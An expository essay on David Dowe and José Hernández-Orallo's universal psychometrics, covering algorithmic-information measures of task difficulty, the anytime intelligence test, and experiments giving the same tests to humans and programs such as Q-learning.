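# David Dowe and universal psychometrics: measuring humans, animals and machines in one framework

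## What universal psychometrics is and how Dowe came to it

Universal psychometrics is the study of how to use one set of concepts to measure the cognitive abilities of any system, whether a person, a chimpanzee, a computer program, or a team that includes all three. José Hernández-Orallo, David L. Dowe and M. Victoria Hernández-Lloreda cautiously presented it as "a subject of study, and eventually a discipline" in *Universal psychometrics* (2014), an article in *Cognitive Systems Research*. Hernández-Orallo is a computer scientist in Valencia, and Dowe is a computer scientist at Monash University in Melbourne. Hernández-Lloreda worked in behavioural science methodology at the Universidad Complutense in Madrid.

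They proposed a common vocabulary more than a test. A *cognitive task* is a computable system that interacts with a subject and gives it a score. An *interface* is the way the task's information, actions and rewards reach a particular subject. A *cognitive ability* is a property that a subject shows through its performance across a class of tasks. Hernández-Orallo (2016) explained in *AI Evaluation* that the new approach starts from the class of tasks, defines it in computational terms, and only then derives a test. This reverses the order in the century-old joke about human psychometrics, that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure.

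Universal psychometrics draws on three older fields. Human psychometrics contributed statistical methods and tests that are quick, stable and easy to give. It also scores people relative to a population, a habit that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wanted to break. An IQ of 115, for example, means that someone is one standard deviation above the average adult, and the number is meaningless without that comparison. Comparative psychology, which studies cognition across species, contributed ways of testing without language. Experimenters can't explain the rules to a dolphin, so they reward it for doing the right thing, and they build a different apparatus to test a bonobo. According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, the field's weakness is that the link between a test and an ability rests more on experience than on theory.

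Artificial intelligence had many competitions, from chess to robot football, but very little measurement. From the late 1990s, however, a few researchers, including Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, had been building tests from algorithmic information theory, the branch of computer science that measures the information in an object by the length of the programs that produce it. This let them measure how hard a problem is without first knowing who can solve it.

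### The machine kingdom

In universal psychometrics, the *machine kingdom* is the set of all systems that could be measured. The name is slightly misleading, because the set also includes people, animals, hybrids and groups. Tests for humans work well because psychologists have specialised them for humans, and the same is true of tests for rats. A common framework therefore seems likely to make all the tests worse.

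Part of the answer is that machines do not form a species. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) pointed out that a machine can have any computable behaviour, which makes the idea of an "average" machine ridiculous. A programmer can even write a machine that fails the easy questions and gets the difficult ones right. Human norms are not a good substitute either. In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, Sanghi and Dowe (2003) described a program of about 960 lines that scored close to the human average on a range of IQ tests, but Dowe never considered it intelligent.

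Hybrids and groups are harder still. No existing test has a reference group for a person with pen and paper, the same person with a telephone and an Internet connection, a swarm, or a mixed crowd of people and programs working on one problem. This was already a practical problem by 2013, when *A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles* gave the bots, hybrids and collectives in social networks, games and virtual worlds as one of the motives for universal psychometrics. An evaluator may not know which kind of subject an online user is.

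Even with humans, a standard test can miss an ability because the person can't respond in the way the test requires. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo gave the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose slow and limited output would have severely lowered his score on a conventional intelligence test. Doctors thought Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome, was in a vegetative state until someone noticed that she could spell out words by blinking. Scott Routley, a Canadian also diagnosed as vegetative, answered yes-or-no questions through mental imagery, which examiners read from brain scans. A *universal test* therefore keeps the task the same and adapts the interface to the subject.

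The 2012 article calls the IQ test a very good instrument for humans, and universal psychometrics was not meant to replace it. The article also concedes that measurement gets harder and less efficient the less the examiner knows about the subject. A laboratory that tests its own program knows a good deal about it and can tailor the test, so the argument from the examiner's ignorance applies only when the examiner really does know little about the subject. I think the argument from hybrids is better, because an examiner who knows everything about a person and a telephone may still have no norm for the two together.

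### The basic concepts

If no population can tell an examiner how hard a problem is, the difficulty has to come from the problem. The starting point is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen reference machine:

K(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, use the string 1010101010101010 as an example. A program can produce it by printing "10" eight times, and a million-digit version needs a program that is barely longer. A program that prints a million digits from fair coin tosses will almost certainly have to contain the digits themselves. The length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine, but switching machines changes it by at most a constant, because a program for one machine will run on another once someone adds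 a translator of fixed length. That translator may be longer than a sixteen-digit string, so the exact length means little for a string that short, but the choice of machine hardly matters for very long strings.

The *universal distribution* turns these lengths into probabilities, giving each object x the weight 2^(−K(x)). An object whose shortest program has 10 bits gets a weight of about one in a thousand; at 20 bits the weight is about one in a million. This is a quantitative form of Occam's razor. Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory in the 1960s, used it to predict how a sequence will continue.

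Unfortunately no procedure can compute K for every string, since some programs run for ever and there is no general way to tell which. *Levin's Kt* gets round this by charging for time as well as length:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (program length + log of running time), over all programs that output x

Suppose that a program of 100 bits takes 2^20 steps to print some string, while another of 110 bits takes 32 steps. Adding the base-2 logarithm of the steps to the length gives 120 for the first and 115 for the second, so the longer program scores lower on Kt, while the shorter one scores lower on K. A search for the minimum Kt always ends, because a program that simply prints the string gives an upper bound, and the search can drop any candidate that exceeds it. Time is counted in computing steps, so a faster computer does not make a problem simpler.

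*Minimum Message Length*, or MML, which Chris Wallace and David Boulton introduced in 1968, applies a similar idea to the choice between theories. It treats a set of data as a message with two parts, first a hypothesis and then the data encoded with its help. The best hypothesis is the one that makes the whole message shortest, so a more complicated hypothesis has to fit the data well enough to make up for its extra length. Suppose a coin has come up heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. "The coin is fair" is short to state, but the tosses then take 1,000 bits. "Heads nine times in ten" takes a few more bits to state, but an efficient code then needs only about 469 for the tosses. With nine heads in ten tosses, the saving is only about five bits, and stating the bias may well take more than that.

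The two parts also matter to Dowe because he and Hernández-Orallo distinguish prediction, which can average over many theories at once, from induction, which looks for the most plausible one. A physicist could forecast an eclipse from a weighted mixture of Ptolemy's, Newton's and Einstein's theories, but the mixture would not explain the eclipse.

*Item response theory* comes from psychometrics, and it approaches difficulty from the opposite side. It models the chance that a subject passes an item, given the subject's ability θ and the item's difficulty b. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the formula is

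P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When ability (θ) equals difficulty (b), the chance of a correct answer is one half; when ability is one unit higher, it is about 73 per cent. The model lets an examiner choose the next question to suit the person answering, and universal psychometrics adopted this adaptive approach. But the difficulties usually come from how a population performs. Only the difference between θ and b enters the formula, so somebody has to set the zero point, commonly at the average ability of the people tested. If the same item is given to schoolchildren and to mathematics students, and each group is scaled separately, it will have two difficulties. The problem is worse with programs, because anyone could add a thousand copies of a weak program to the sample and make every item look harder.

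### From message lengths to the Turing test

Dowe came to universal psychometrics through MML. He earned his doctorate, on program verification, in 1991, and within a year was publishing with Wallace, who held the foundation chair of computer science at Monash. Dowe's own list of publications, *David Dowe*, shows that in the following years he applied MML to protein structure, bushfires and the psychology of grieving families, and ran football-tipping competitions with information-theoretic scoring. The first item on intelligence is a talk called "MML and the Turing test", given on 27 February 1996. Dowe writes that "it all began" for him at about that time.

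A machine passes the Turing test if it converses so well that a judge takes it for a human. In *A computational extension to the Turing Test* (1997), which they followed with a later version in 1998, Dowe and Alan Hajek added a condition. As Sanghi and Dowe quote it, the machine should also "have a concise, compressed representation of the subject domain". The condition was aimed partly at the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Another familiar worry is a machine that looks up its replies in a gigantic table of conversations, which might fool the judge but would fail the added condition because the table is not concise.

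Their argument for compression was an argument for inductive inference, the step from particular observations to a general rule. Sanghi and Dowe restate it, listing memory, deduction and induction as traits that seem necessary for human intelligence and that IQ tests examine. They rank induction highest because people remember Newton, Darwin and Einstein chiefly for the theories they inferred. That shows what we admire in scientists, which is not quite the same as what a mind needs. A better reason is that a system without induction can deal only with cases someone has already stored in it.

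Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call inductive inference a necessary though possibly "not sufficient" requirement. A test that consists of continuing sequences leaves out most of the planning, attention and perception that a subject needs once its actions have consequences. Defenders of induction reply that it also uses memory to store observations and deduction to check theories against them. Compression is an incomplete criterion too, because a pocket calculator holds arithmetic in a very compact form even though its engineers did the inferring.

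There is also some doubt about what kind of test this was. Dowe and Hajek put "non-behavioural" in the title of their 1998 paper, which fits a requirement about the machine's internal workings. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later described the proposal as a Turing test enriched with compression exercises, which a judge can mark from the answers alone. The later work took this exercise-based approach.

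### The anYnt project

Hernández-Orallo had meanwhile reached much the same ideas independently. In 1998 he and Neus Minaya-Collado defined intelligence in terms of compression and devised the C-test, a set of letter series whose difficulty was calculated from a variant of Kt. The two lines of work were combined in a project called "Anytime Universal Intelligence", or anYnt, which ran from September 2009 to December 2011. Spain's Ministry of Education and Science funded it under a scheme that accepted 14 of 98 proposals, according to the anYnt project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page. The team had five members, including the three people who wrote the 2014 article.

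In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) list three aims for the test. It should be formal, with definitions drawn from algorithmic information theory; universal, so that any kind of subject can take it; and *anytime*, so that the examiner can stop at any moment but gets a more reliable score with more time. The project produced a theoretical design in 2010 and then a prototype, which the team gave to people and to a simple learning program.

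Dowe and Hernández-Orallo share the credit for universal psychometrics, though Dowe's account gives Hernández-Orallo more of it. In an endorsement of Hernández-Orallo's book *The Measure of All Minds* on Cambridge University Press's site, Dowe lists universal psychometrics among "Hernández-Orallo's related notions". Dowe brought MML from his earlier work, along with the proposal he made with Hajek to build it into a test of intelligence.

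### Why measure machines

Dowe put the case to the public several times in 2011. Programs had by then beaten humans at chess and at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. In *Keeping tabs on Skynet*, a Monash statement from September 2011, he called such victories "very specialised indications" of intelligence. He and his colleagues wanted a broader indication, which he said could help in assessing the progress of AI and "in driving development". The hope of driving development goes back to his 2010 paper with Hernández-Orallo, in which they wrote that an engineer would ideally define intelligence first, then find a workable way to measure it, and only then build the intelligent system.

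An undated release, Monash University's *Universal tests of intelligence*, describes how such a test might work without language. A subject who had never seen noughts and crosses would have to discover by trial and error that three in a row wins. Correct moves would earn a suitable reward, money for a human and a banana for a chimpanzee, and the problems would get harder or easier with the subject's success. (Press reports were less careful. "We haven't said everything that they say we say", the anYnt page warns.)

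Hernández-Orallo and Dowe gave their fullest popular argument in The Conversation's *Mammals, machines and mind games. Who's the smartest?* (2011). They wrote that a machine's designers can give it almost any behaviour, and that reading all of its code may still not reveal what it will do, so someone has to test it. They also made the bolder claim that if a test can measure any machine accurately, then by the Church–Turing thesis it can measure any animal, including humans. The thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out any effective procedure. Extending it to animals requires the further assumption that what an animal does is computable, which many scientists would grant but the thesis does not establish. Testers would also still need a way to get the animal to take the test, such as rewarding a chimpanzee with bananas, because a proof that some machine could imitate the animal does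 not provide one.

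## The theory: task, difficulty and ability for any subject

In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo describes a subject as a physically computable interactive system, meaning it works with limited time and memory. A cognitive task is another such system with a score function attached.

*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) illustrates this with a task that comparative psychologists have given to salamanders, pigeons, bears and elephants. Talon, a bottlenose dolphin in the Florida Keys, saw pairs of boards with different numbers of dots and earned a reward for choosing the board with fewer. Adult humans find this easy if they are allowed to count, and a fairly simple program can do it perfectly.

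Talon's reward gives him feedback on how he is doing, while the examiner receives a separate score, which need not be the sum of the rewards. Signals can pass at any moment instead of in turns, so that tests of reaction time can be defined. The boards also have to vary at random, because a subject that saw the same pair every time could memorise "left".

Talon's interface has to be boards that he can see from the water, while a program's can be a list of numbers. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo require that an interface neither add information about the task nor hide any, and they suggest a one-to-one mapping between the two sets of signals. They add that this is not quite enough, because such a mapping can still perform part of the task. For example, an interface that showed each board as a numeral followed by the positions of the dots would give the subject the same information as Talon, but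 it would also have counted the dots for the subject.

A *task class* is a set of tasks with a probability for each. A subject's result on the class is its average score:

Ψ(π) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

Here π is the subject, μ is a task, p(μ) is the task's probability, and E[R(π, μ)] is the subject's expected score on the task, between 0 and 1.

### Difficulty and ability

In the 2015 version, the examiner can calculate difficulty without a population. The examiner first sets a tolerance, which is the most error a solution can have and still count as solving the task. A *policy*, or way of behaving, is acceptable if it stays within the tolerance. The task's difficulty is the logarithm of the number of computing steps a search would need to find and check an acceptable policy.

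Suppose that the easiest acceptable policy to find is a program of 20 bits that runs for 1,024 steps. There are about a million programs of that length, and running each of them for 1,024 steps takes about 2^30 steps in all, so the difficulty is 30. In general,

difficulty(μ) = the smallest value of (program length + log of running time), over all acceptable policies for μ

This is Levin's Kt applied to the solution of a task. Hernández-Orallo adds a term for tasks that involve chance, where a candidate policy may need many trials before anyone can be confident it works.

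The tolerance matters a good deal. A dolphin that chose the board with less paint on it would often be right, and if the examiner is lenient, that policy may be acceptable and easier to find than counting. The method also doesn't give the difficulty of a single item taken alone, because an item is easy or hard only as part of a task with many items. A subject that only ever faces one sum can memorise the answer, whether the sum is "30 + 0" or one that looks harder.

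An *agent response curve* plots one subject's score against task difficulty, whereas the usual curve in item response theory shows how people of different ability do on one item. Two subjects' curves can cross, with one better at easy tasks and the other at hard ones, and a single average would not show this.

Each cognitive ability corresponds to a class of tasks, so merging two classes gives a more general ability. General intelligence is at the top of this hierarchy because its class contains every cognitive task. But people still have to decide which tasks belong to, say, spatial ability, because this can't be calculated. In his Cambridge University Press book, Hernández-Orallo concedes that deriving one test formally "proves almost nothing if we cannot generalise these ideas" to other tasks.

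These definitions do not refer to other subjects, so adding weak programs to the sample does not change any subject's score. Two laboratories that agree on the tasks, the reference machine, the tolerance and the weights can compare a chimpanzee in one with a program in the other, even if neither has tested any other subject. The scores are absolute only in the sense that they depend on these agreed choices and not on a population.

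Social abilities are an exception, as *AI Evaluation* acknowledges in a parenthesis. When subjects play against each other, the result depends on who the other players are. A negotiator who does well against stubborn opponents may do badly against devious ones. An examiner could use a fixed set of programs as opponents and treat them as part of the task, but the score would then apply only to those opponents. Choosing the opponents at random does not help much either, because a randomly generated environment will almost never contain social behaviour.

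### Legg and Hutter's measure

The definitions leave open which tasks to include and how much each should count. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed including all of them. Their measure, which they called *universal intelligence*, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum is over every computable environment μ, where an environment is a task with rewards. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so the weights follow the universal distribution. V(π, μ) is the subject's expected total reward in μ, which cannot exceed 1.

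Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can give the same positive weight to infinitely many environments and have the weights add up to 1. Another reason for unequal weighting comes from the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which show that, averaged over all possible problems under certain distributions, no method does better than any other. If a subject has to predict the next bit of a sequence and all sequences are equally likely, the next bit is as likely to be 0 as 1, whatever came before. Every predictor would then be right half the time on average, so a measure of general ability could not distinguish one subject from another.

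The theorems apply only if shuffling the problems leaves their probabilities unchanged. Hernández-Orallo argues that this is implausible for real problems, which come from physical laws and living creatures and so tend to have patterns. Under a universal distribution, patterned problems are more likely than random ones, and one method can beat another on average. The advantage can be substantial for induction but seems to be very small for optimisation. This is a good argument against treating all problems as equally likely, but it does not show that 2^(−K) is the right alternative or which reference machine to choose.

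Hernández-Orallo and Dowe valued the definition because theorists can use it to work out how idealised agents would score. They objected to using it as a test because K is uncomputable, and both the number of environments and the subject's lifetime in each are infinite. Many environments also provide no information about the subject, such as one that gives the same reward whatever the subject does.

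The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem. Changing the machine can alter K by up to a constant, which becomes a multiplicative factor in the weights, so a difference of ten bits makes an environment count about a thousand times more or less. An environment may get half the total weight under one machine and almost none under another. Hernández-Orallo (2014) points out in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* that a universal distribution can approximate any computable distribution as closely as one likes. Legg and Hutter's formula can therefore yield virtually any measure of performance, given a suitable machine.

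The third objection is that easy environments dominate. By Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's rough count, the sixteen or so environments with a complexity of 4 or less receive about 95 per cent of the weight. In an invented example with one task at each of five levels, agent A is excellent at simple tasks and hopeless at hard ones, while agent B is mediocre at all of them.

| Level | Weight | Normalised weight | Agent A | Agent B |
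|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.516 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.258 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.129 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.065 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both agents have an unweighted average of 0.5. Weighting raises A's score to about 0.84, because 77 per cent of the weight is on the two easiest levels, and leaves B's at 0.5. B's success at level 5, where A fails completely, adds less than 0.02 to B's score.

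The example equates complexity with difficulty, but in the theory a high K is necessary for difficulty and not sufficient. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment with two possible actions at each step, in which one sequence of actions opens up a complicated region and every other sequence leads somewhere simple. The whole environment is complex because its program has to describe the complicated region. If the sequence is ten actions long, a subject acting at random will miss it 1,023 times out of 1,024 and find the environment easy.

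In the example, the weight also halves at each level, but the actual rate depends on how the reference machine encodes its programs. A level's total weight is the weight of one task multiplied by the number of tasks at that level. If programs are strings of 4-bit characters and one character is reserved to mark the end, each extra character lowers the total by only a sixteenth. With 12-bit characters, the total falls by one part in 4,096, so it stays almost flat over many levels. The 95 per cent figure therefore applies to one kind of coding. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proved, according to his 2014 note, that the average difficulty is infinite when K is the difficulty and 2^(−K) is the weight. Most of the weight can still be on easy tasks, because a long enough tail of very hard ones raises the average.

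### The anytime test

The 2010 test kept the idea that intelligence is success across many environments, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that people could give in practice. They replaced K with a variant of Kt that adds the logarithm of the environment's longest response time over a fixed number of interactions. This variant is computable, and it discourages the use of slow environments.

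They also required each environment to be *reward-sensitive*, meaning that at every point the subject has at least two courses of action that lead to different rewards within a set number of moves. Draughts fails this condition because some positions are lost whatever the player does, although awarding points for losing slowly would fix this. Each environment must also be *balanced*, with rewards between −1 and 1 and an expected total of zero for a subject that acts at random. If all rewards were positive, a program could accumulate a high total by acting quickly at random.

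The test then adapts to the subject. It begins at complexity level 1 and gives the subject one microsecond. Each round goes as follows:

1. The examiner's program picks an unused environment at about the current level.
2. The subject interacts with it until the time runs out, and the program records the average reward.
3. The level changes by half the reward times the current level, so a reward of 0.5 at level 4 raises the level to 5 and a reward of −0.5 lowers it to 3.
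4. The time allowed grows by half.

A human can do nothing in a microsecond, but the 35th round lasts about a second, and all 35 rounds together take about three seconds. Whenever the examiner stops, the result is the average reward over all the environments used.

Several details are meant to prevent cheating. A subject might try to fail narrowly, drop back to easy environments and collect high rewards there. But the level changes in proportion to the reward, so a large drop requires large negative rewards, which count in the final average. Another subject might make one lucky move and then do nothing. The formula for the average reward therefore discards more of the latest rewards the longer the subject is idle.

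These safeguards don't fix a problem with the final average. A subject that has reached its limit goes up a level and down again, earning roughly as much as it loses. Over a long test its average will stay close to zero, whether the limit is level 5 or level 50. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expected complex environments to contain enough simple patterns for an intelligent subject to keep earning something, but they had yet to confirm that the score would settle above zero. They also suggested looking at how the results change with the level, which seems more useful than the average, though they proposed it only as extra information.

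Scores also still depend on the reference machine. A longer test reduces this dependence by covering more environments, but the examiner must still choose a machine or a class of environments to draw from. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe said this made it hard, if not impossible, to predict precisely what most agents would score. The exception was the random agent, which should score zero.

### Weighting by difficulty

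The 2014 article made it possible to separate two choices that Legg and Hutter's formula runs together. One of its propositions, which Hernández-Orallo restates in his note of that year, rewrites a subject's average result level by level:

Ψ(π) = Σ p(h) · Ψ_h(π)

Ψ_h(π) is the subject's average score on tasks of difficulty h, which is the height of its agent response curve at h, and p(h) is the weight of that difficulty. The equation is only a rearrangement, but it lets an examiner decide how much each difficulty should count and then, separately, which tasks to use at that difficulty.

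Hernández-Orallo's intuition was that hard tasks should count more than easy ones, or at least as much. In the invented example, equal weights produce a tie at 0.5. Weights proportional to the level, from 1 to 5, leave B at 0.5 and reduce A to 0.3. A can therefore win, draw or lose depending on the weights, and the right choice of weights depends on what the examiner wants to know, not on mathematics alone. A hospital choosing a program to handle routine requests, for example, might reasonably prefer A.

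The note also defines difficulty by the complexity of the policy instead of the environment's. For the letter series of the C-test the two were the same, because the program that generates a series is also its solution. In an interactive task, the complexity of the environment is roughly an upper limit on the complexity of an acceptable policy, and a very complex environment may have a very simple acceptable policy. An examiner can therefore pick a difficulty and either draw tasks of that difficulty, or draw a policy of that complexity and generate a task that the policy solves.

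Measuring the length of a policy still requires a reference machine. The choice of machine matters less here, because changing it shifts a task's difficulty by a limited amount and no longer multiplies the task's weight. That shift could still be larger than the range of difficulty over which a subject goes from passing every task to failing every task. The examiner also has to choose the tolerance and the distribution of tasks within each difficulty level.

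Dowe later helped bring computed difficulty back into psychometrics. In *An Information-Theoretic Predictive Model for the Accuracy of AI Agents Adapted From Psychometrics*, Chmait, Dowe and colleagues added algorithmic complexity to item response theory to estimate how accurate an agent will be. Their model also accounts for how many solutions a task has, and it provides a guaranteed lower bound on the agent's accuracy.

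### How universal a test can be

A subject may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the interface does not suit it. In *How universal can an intelligence test be?*, Dowe and Hernández Orallo (2014) treated universality as a matter of degree, and a preprint version sets out the mathematics. They call a particular choice of timing and resolution a *configuration*, θ. Timing includes how long the subject has to answer and how long the information stays in view. Ayumu, a chimpanzee, could note the positions of the numerals 1 to 9 after seeing them for 60 milliseconds. Many humans struggle to catch even one numeral in that time, so an examiner who showed them arithmetic problems that briefly would learn very little about their arithmetic.

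Their answer is to give the subject the benefit of its best configuration:

U(π, M, Θ) = max over θ in Θ of [ lim as τ → ∞ of Υ(π, M, θ, τ) ]

Υ is any ordinary test on the task class M, τ is the time spent on it, and Θ is the set of configurations. The examiner would test the subject under every configuration for as long as needed and keep the highest result. No one can do that, so in practice the examiner has to search. After a poor score, the examiner tries either an easier task or a different configuration, and after a good one, keeps the configuration and makes the task harder.

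The search grows as the examiner knows less. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo distinguish five levels of universality:

| Level | What the examiner does not know | What the examiner has to do first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant | Give the test |
| 2 | The right timing and resolution | Search the configurations |
| 3 | Also the channel of communication | Use known rewards to find a channel |
| 4 | Also what the subject finds rewarding | Work out its goals from its behaviour |
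| 5 | Also which agent to test, or whether there is one | Find the subject |

A zoo tester who knows that an animal likes fish, but not whether it attends to sounds or lights, is at level 3. At level 4 the tester has to prod the subject and watch what happens, as children do with insects. Level 5 resembles the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, except that the tester can interact with whatever is there. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest looking for signals of intermediate complexity, since a pulsar's signal is too regular and background noise has no structure.

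A test of this kind tends to underestimate a subject's ability, because the examiner reports the best result found so far and a better configuration may remain untried. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note that researchers have long underestimated animals in this way. For the same reason, the measure is at most *semi-computable*. Further searching can raise the estimate, but when there are infinitely many configurations, no procedure can establish that it will not rise again. Limiting the configurations and the agents' resources would make the measure computable but would exclude some subjects.

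In a short test, chance can produce the opposite error. Suppose a subject guesses between two boards, ten times with each of 20 interfaces. It has about a two in three chance of getting eight or more right with at least one of them. The formula avoids this by letting the testing time go to infinity, but a real examiner would have to repeat the test with the interface that scored best.

With more testing, the examiner may end up training the subject. For any universal Turing machine there are sequences of inputs that would make it behave as intelligently as one likes, so a long enough search could in principle create the ability it was meant to detect. The score would then mix what the subject can do with what it could learn to do. An examiner can avoid this with some programs by resetting them before each trial, but can't reset an animal such as a dolphin. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded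 that a fully universal test of every natural and artificial agent, in a reasonable time, is "just a theoretical idea". They thought universal tests more feasible in restricted settings such as virtual worlds, where the examiner already knows some of what the table lists.

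## Experiments that gave the same tests to humans and machines

An examiner who can calculate the difficulty of a question does not need a population to set the scale, but someone still has to find out how real subjects do on it. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado tried this with people in 1998, using the letter series of their C-test. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues give three examples, where k is the difficulty calculated from Kt:

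| k | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

In the first series, each letter is three places after the previous one. The second interleaves two series, one running backwards (a, z, y, x) and the other forwards in steps of two (a, c, e, g).

Any such series could also continue differently under a more contrived rule, so the designers kept only series whose rule had no exceptions and no alternative of similar complexity. This reduced but did not remove the influence of the reference machine. A formula set the scale for k, but the designers relied on their own impressions when they chose values from 7 to 14, because easier series looked trivial to them and harder ones looked very hard.

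The people who took the C-test also took IQ tests, and the two sets of scores correlated strongly. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the experimental procedure amateur and concede that many other difficult tasks correlate with IQ. The correlation suggests that a test built from a formula can rank people much as a conventional test does, but it gives no reason to expect that such a test would rank machines sensibly.

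### IQ tests for machines

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado had planned to give the C-test to other kinds of subjects, but Sanghi and Dowe's 2003 program made this look much less promising. The program, an undergraduate project, took about a quarter of a semester. It used keywords to work out a question's type and then tried a stock of rules, such as adding a constant, multiplying by one, or the Fibonacci sequence. For word puzzles it used a list of 25,143 words. It could look, for example, for two letters that complete a word beginning with "wi" and start a word ending in "nt" ("de" gives "wide" and "dent"). Someone first had to retype the question in a form the program could read.

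Sanghi and Dowe reformatted most of the questions before entering them. If the program could not handle a type of question, such as those with pictures, they gave it the average score for guessing, which was a quarter of a mark for a question with four options.

The program's scores on twelve tests ranged from 59 to 112.5 and averaged 96.27. Eight of the tests were by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and the program averaged about 105.5 on those. On the other four it scored 108, 84, 60 and 59. Counting Eysenck's eight tests as one would lower the average to about 83. The program did well on mathematics and patterns and badly on language and general knowledge. Sanghi and Dowe note that people often show the opposite pattern.

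The same program could score slightly better than humans on the C-test, and it solved some series with a high k. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call this a "fatal torpedo" for their research plan. A high k means that finding the rule from scratch would take a long search, but the program already contained the common rules. A series with a high k can therefore be easy for a subject whose programmer has supplied the rule.

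In February 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged AI researchers to measure their programs with IQ tests. He directed the challenge first at Watson, the IBM program that won at *Jeopardy!*, and offered to have his editorial board and other intelligence researchers develop a unique set of tests for it. At the first of two levels, programmers could see the types of test in advance. At the second they could not, and Detterman wrote that only a computer that passed this level "could be said to be truly intelligent".

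Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that Sanghi's program was already an attempt at the challenge. It arguably qualified only for the first level, though it had passed some tests it had not seen before. They accepted that the board could devise tests that an average human would pass and the program would fail. But programmers would then improve their programs, and the board would have to find new questions. The tests would become a kind of CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, which separates people only from current machines and has to change when machines improve.

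They also attacked the statistical basis for using IQ tests on machines. Psychologists judge a test partly by its *g loading*, its correlation with the general factor that underlies people's scores on many different tests. Completing series has a high g loading in humans, yet a small program can do it. Reading distorted letters presumably has a very low g loading, yet it was still hard for machines in 2012. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues explain the underlying problem in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*. An IQ test samples narrow abilities, on the assumption that they reflect a person's abilities across a broad range of tasks. That assumption may fail for a program.

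This is a strong objection to interpreting a machine's IQ score like a person's. It is weaker against Detterman's second level, because a broad, secret set of tests that nobody had chosen with machines in mind would not be a CAPTCHA, and a program with a dozen built-in rules would probably do badly on it. The dispute returned when researchers gave IQ tests to language models.

### Twenty people and a learning algorithm

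If tests made for humans were unsuitable, researchers could instead build one from the theory and give it to both humans and machines. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues did this in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), using a simplified version of the anytime test, later called Λone. The human subjects were 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50. The machine subject was Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation and corrects it with experience.

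The test takes place in a small network of cells. An action may lead from one cell to another, and the connections are random, so there is no left or right to rely on. Two programmed agents called Good and Evil also move around the network, both repeating the same sequence of actions. Good leaves a positive reward in its cell and Evil leaves a negative one. The subject collects whatever is in the cell it moves to, and rewards left in other cells disappear. Since all three move at once, the subject has to discover which agent is Good and does best by predicting where Good will go next.

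As in the anytime test, a subject that moves at random has an expected average reward of zero. The test had seven environments, with three to nine cells each. The smallest allowed 20 steps and the largest 80, and the team expected a person to take about 20 minutes to complete all 350 steps.

The people saw coloured squares on a screen and used a mouse to choose where to move. The team avoided symbols with an obvious meaning, such as a skull and crossbones for Evil. An upward arrow in a green circle showed a positive reward, and a downward arrow in a red circle showed a negative one. Q-learning received its rewards as numbers, along with a description of each cell's contents. Both the people and Q-learning received information about the whole network.

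The team generated 20 versions of the test and gave each one to a person and to Q-learning. The mean reward was 0.237 for people (standard deviation 0.150) and 0.259 for Q-learning (standard deviation 0.122). An analysis of variance found no significant difference between the two (F(1,19) = 0.461, p = 0.506). If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about half the time. The number of cells had no significant effect either.

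The team also estimated the complexity of each environment by compressing the sequence of actions that Good and Evil followed. One sequence of 26 symbols, for example, compressed to a length of 19. Rewards fell as complexity rose, with a correlation of −0.257 for the people and −0.444 for Q-learning. Complexity therefore accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in the people's rewards and 20 per cent of the variation in Q-learning's. The correlations within each size of network were as follows:

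| Cells | Steps | Humans | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | −0.474 | −0.612 |
| 4 | 30 | −0.134 | −0.538 |
| 5 | 40 | −0.367 | −0.526 |
| 6 | 50 | −0.515 | −0.403 |
| 7 | 60 | −0.282 | −0.442 |
| 8 | 70 | −0.189 | −0.387 |
| 9 | 80 | −0.146 | −0.465 |

All seven correlations were significant for Q-learning, but only those for three and six cells were significant for people. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest that this may be because people carry over what they learned from one exercise to the next, whereas a program can start afresh, but they say they would need more data to confirm it. The people also differed from one another, while the algorithm was the same every time. With so little data, even the difference between the two overall correlations could be due to chance.

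### What the equal scores mean

The experiment showed that people and a program can take the same formally defined test through different interfaces, and that the calculated complexity was somewhat related to how well both did. The scores were a problem because Q-learning, which the team did not consider very intelligent, did as well as a group of academics.

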